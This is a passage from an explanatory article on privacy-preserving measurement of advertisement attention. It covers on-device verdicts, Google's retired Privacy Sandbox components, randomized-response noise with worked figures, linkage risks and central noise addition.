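The visitor would still have to trust the site, which writes the script and could change it at any time to send the whole trajectory. A browser could enforce the promise by running the model in a sandbox, where code cannot contact a server, and releasing only the verdict. Without such enforcement, on-device processing mainly protects visitors to sites whose operators already want to behave well. It also doesn't help someone who objects to the verdict itself.

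Google built some of the necessary parts for its Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for older forms of tracking. Shared Storage let code work on data in a restricted environment, and Private Aggregation let that code contribute to noisy totals instead of reporting on individuals. In October 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire both, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value. Google also retired On-Device Personalization, a related system for Android phones.

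Chavez says Google will keep working on a common web standard for attribution, which connects advertisements to later actions such as purchases. A shop could use it to learn whether an advertisement led to sales while protecting individual customers, but not to learn how many people noticed the advertisement. A site that wants to measure overall attention while protecting individual visitors will probably have to build its own system.

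### Reporting noisy totals

In one simple system, each browser sometimes lies. It sends the model's real verdict three-quarters of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. If $q$ is the share of visitors the model flags as having noticed and $r$ is the share of "noticed" reports that the site receives, then

$$r = 0.75q + 0.25(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{r-0.25}{0.5}$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 visitors, the model flagged 58.1% of them. The site would receive "noticed" reports from about 54.1%, and the formula would convert that back to 58.1%. The site could then correct for the model's own errors as before and get the true share, 66%.

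The extra noise roughly doubles the margin of error on that final figure, from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. With only 1,000 visitors, the margin would grow from about 9 points to about 18, so this method suits large sites much better than small ones.

Each visitor gains some deniability. A "noticed" report would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 79.5% without the lies. Assuming that everyone noticed would be right 66% of the time. The protection weakens if the site can link reports from the same person, because the random lies tend to cancel out. One report is at most three times as likely under one verdict as under the other, but a set of ten can be up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as likely under one explanation as under another. To prevent this, the browser would have to limit how often it reports or keep the site from linking the reports.

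The site could instead collect the true verdicts and add noise once, to the total. For the same formal level of privacy, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with about 274 when every browser adds its own. But whoever adds the noise has to hold the true verdicts first. An independent organisation could do this if visitors and advertisers both trusted it and it deleted the individual verdicts.
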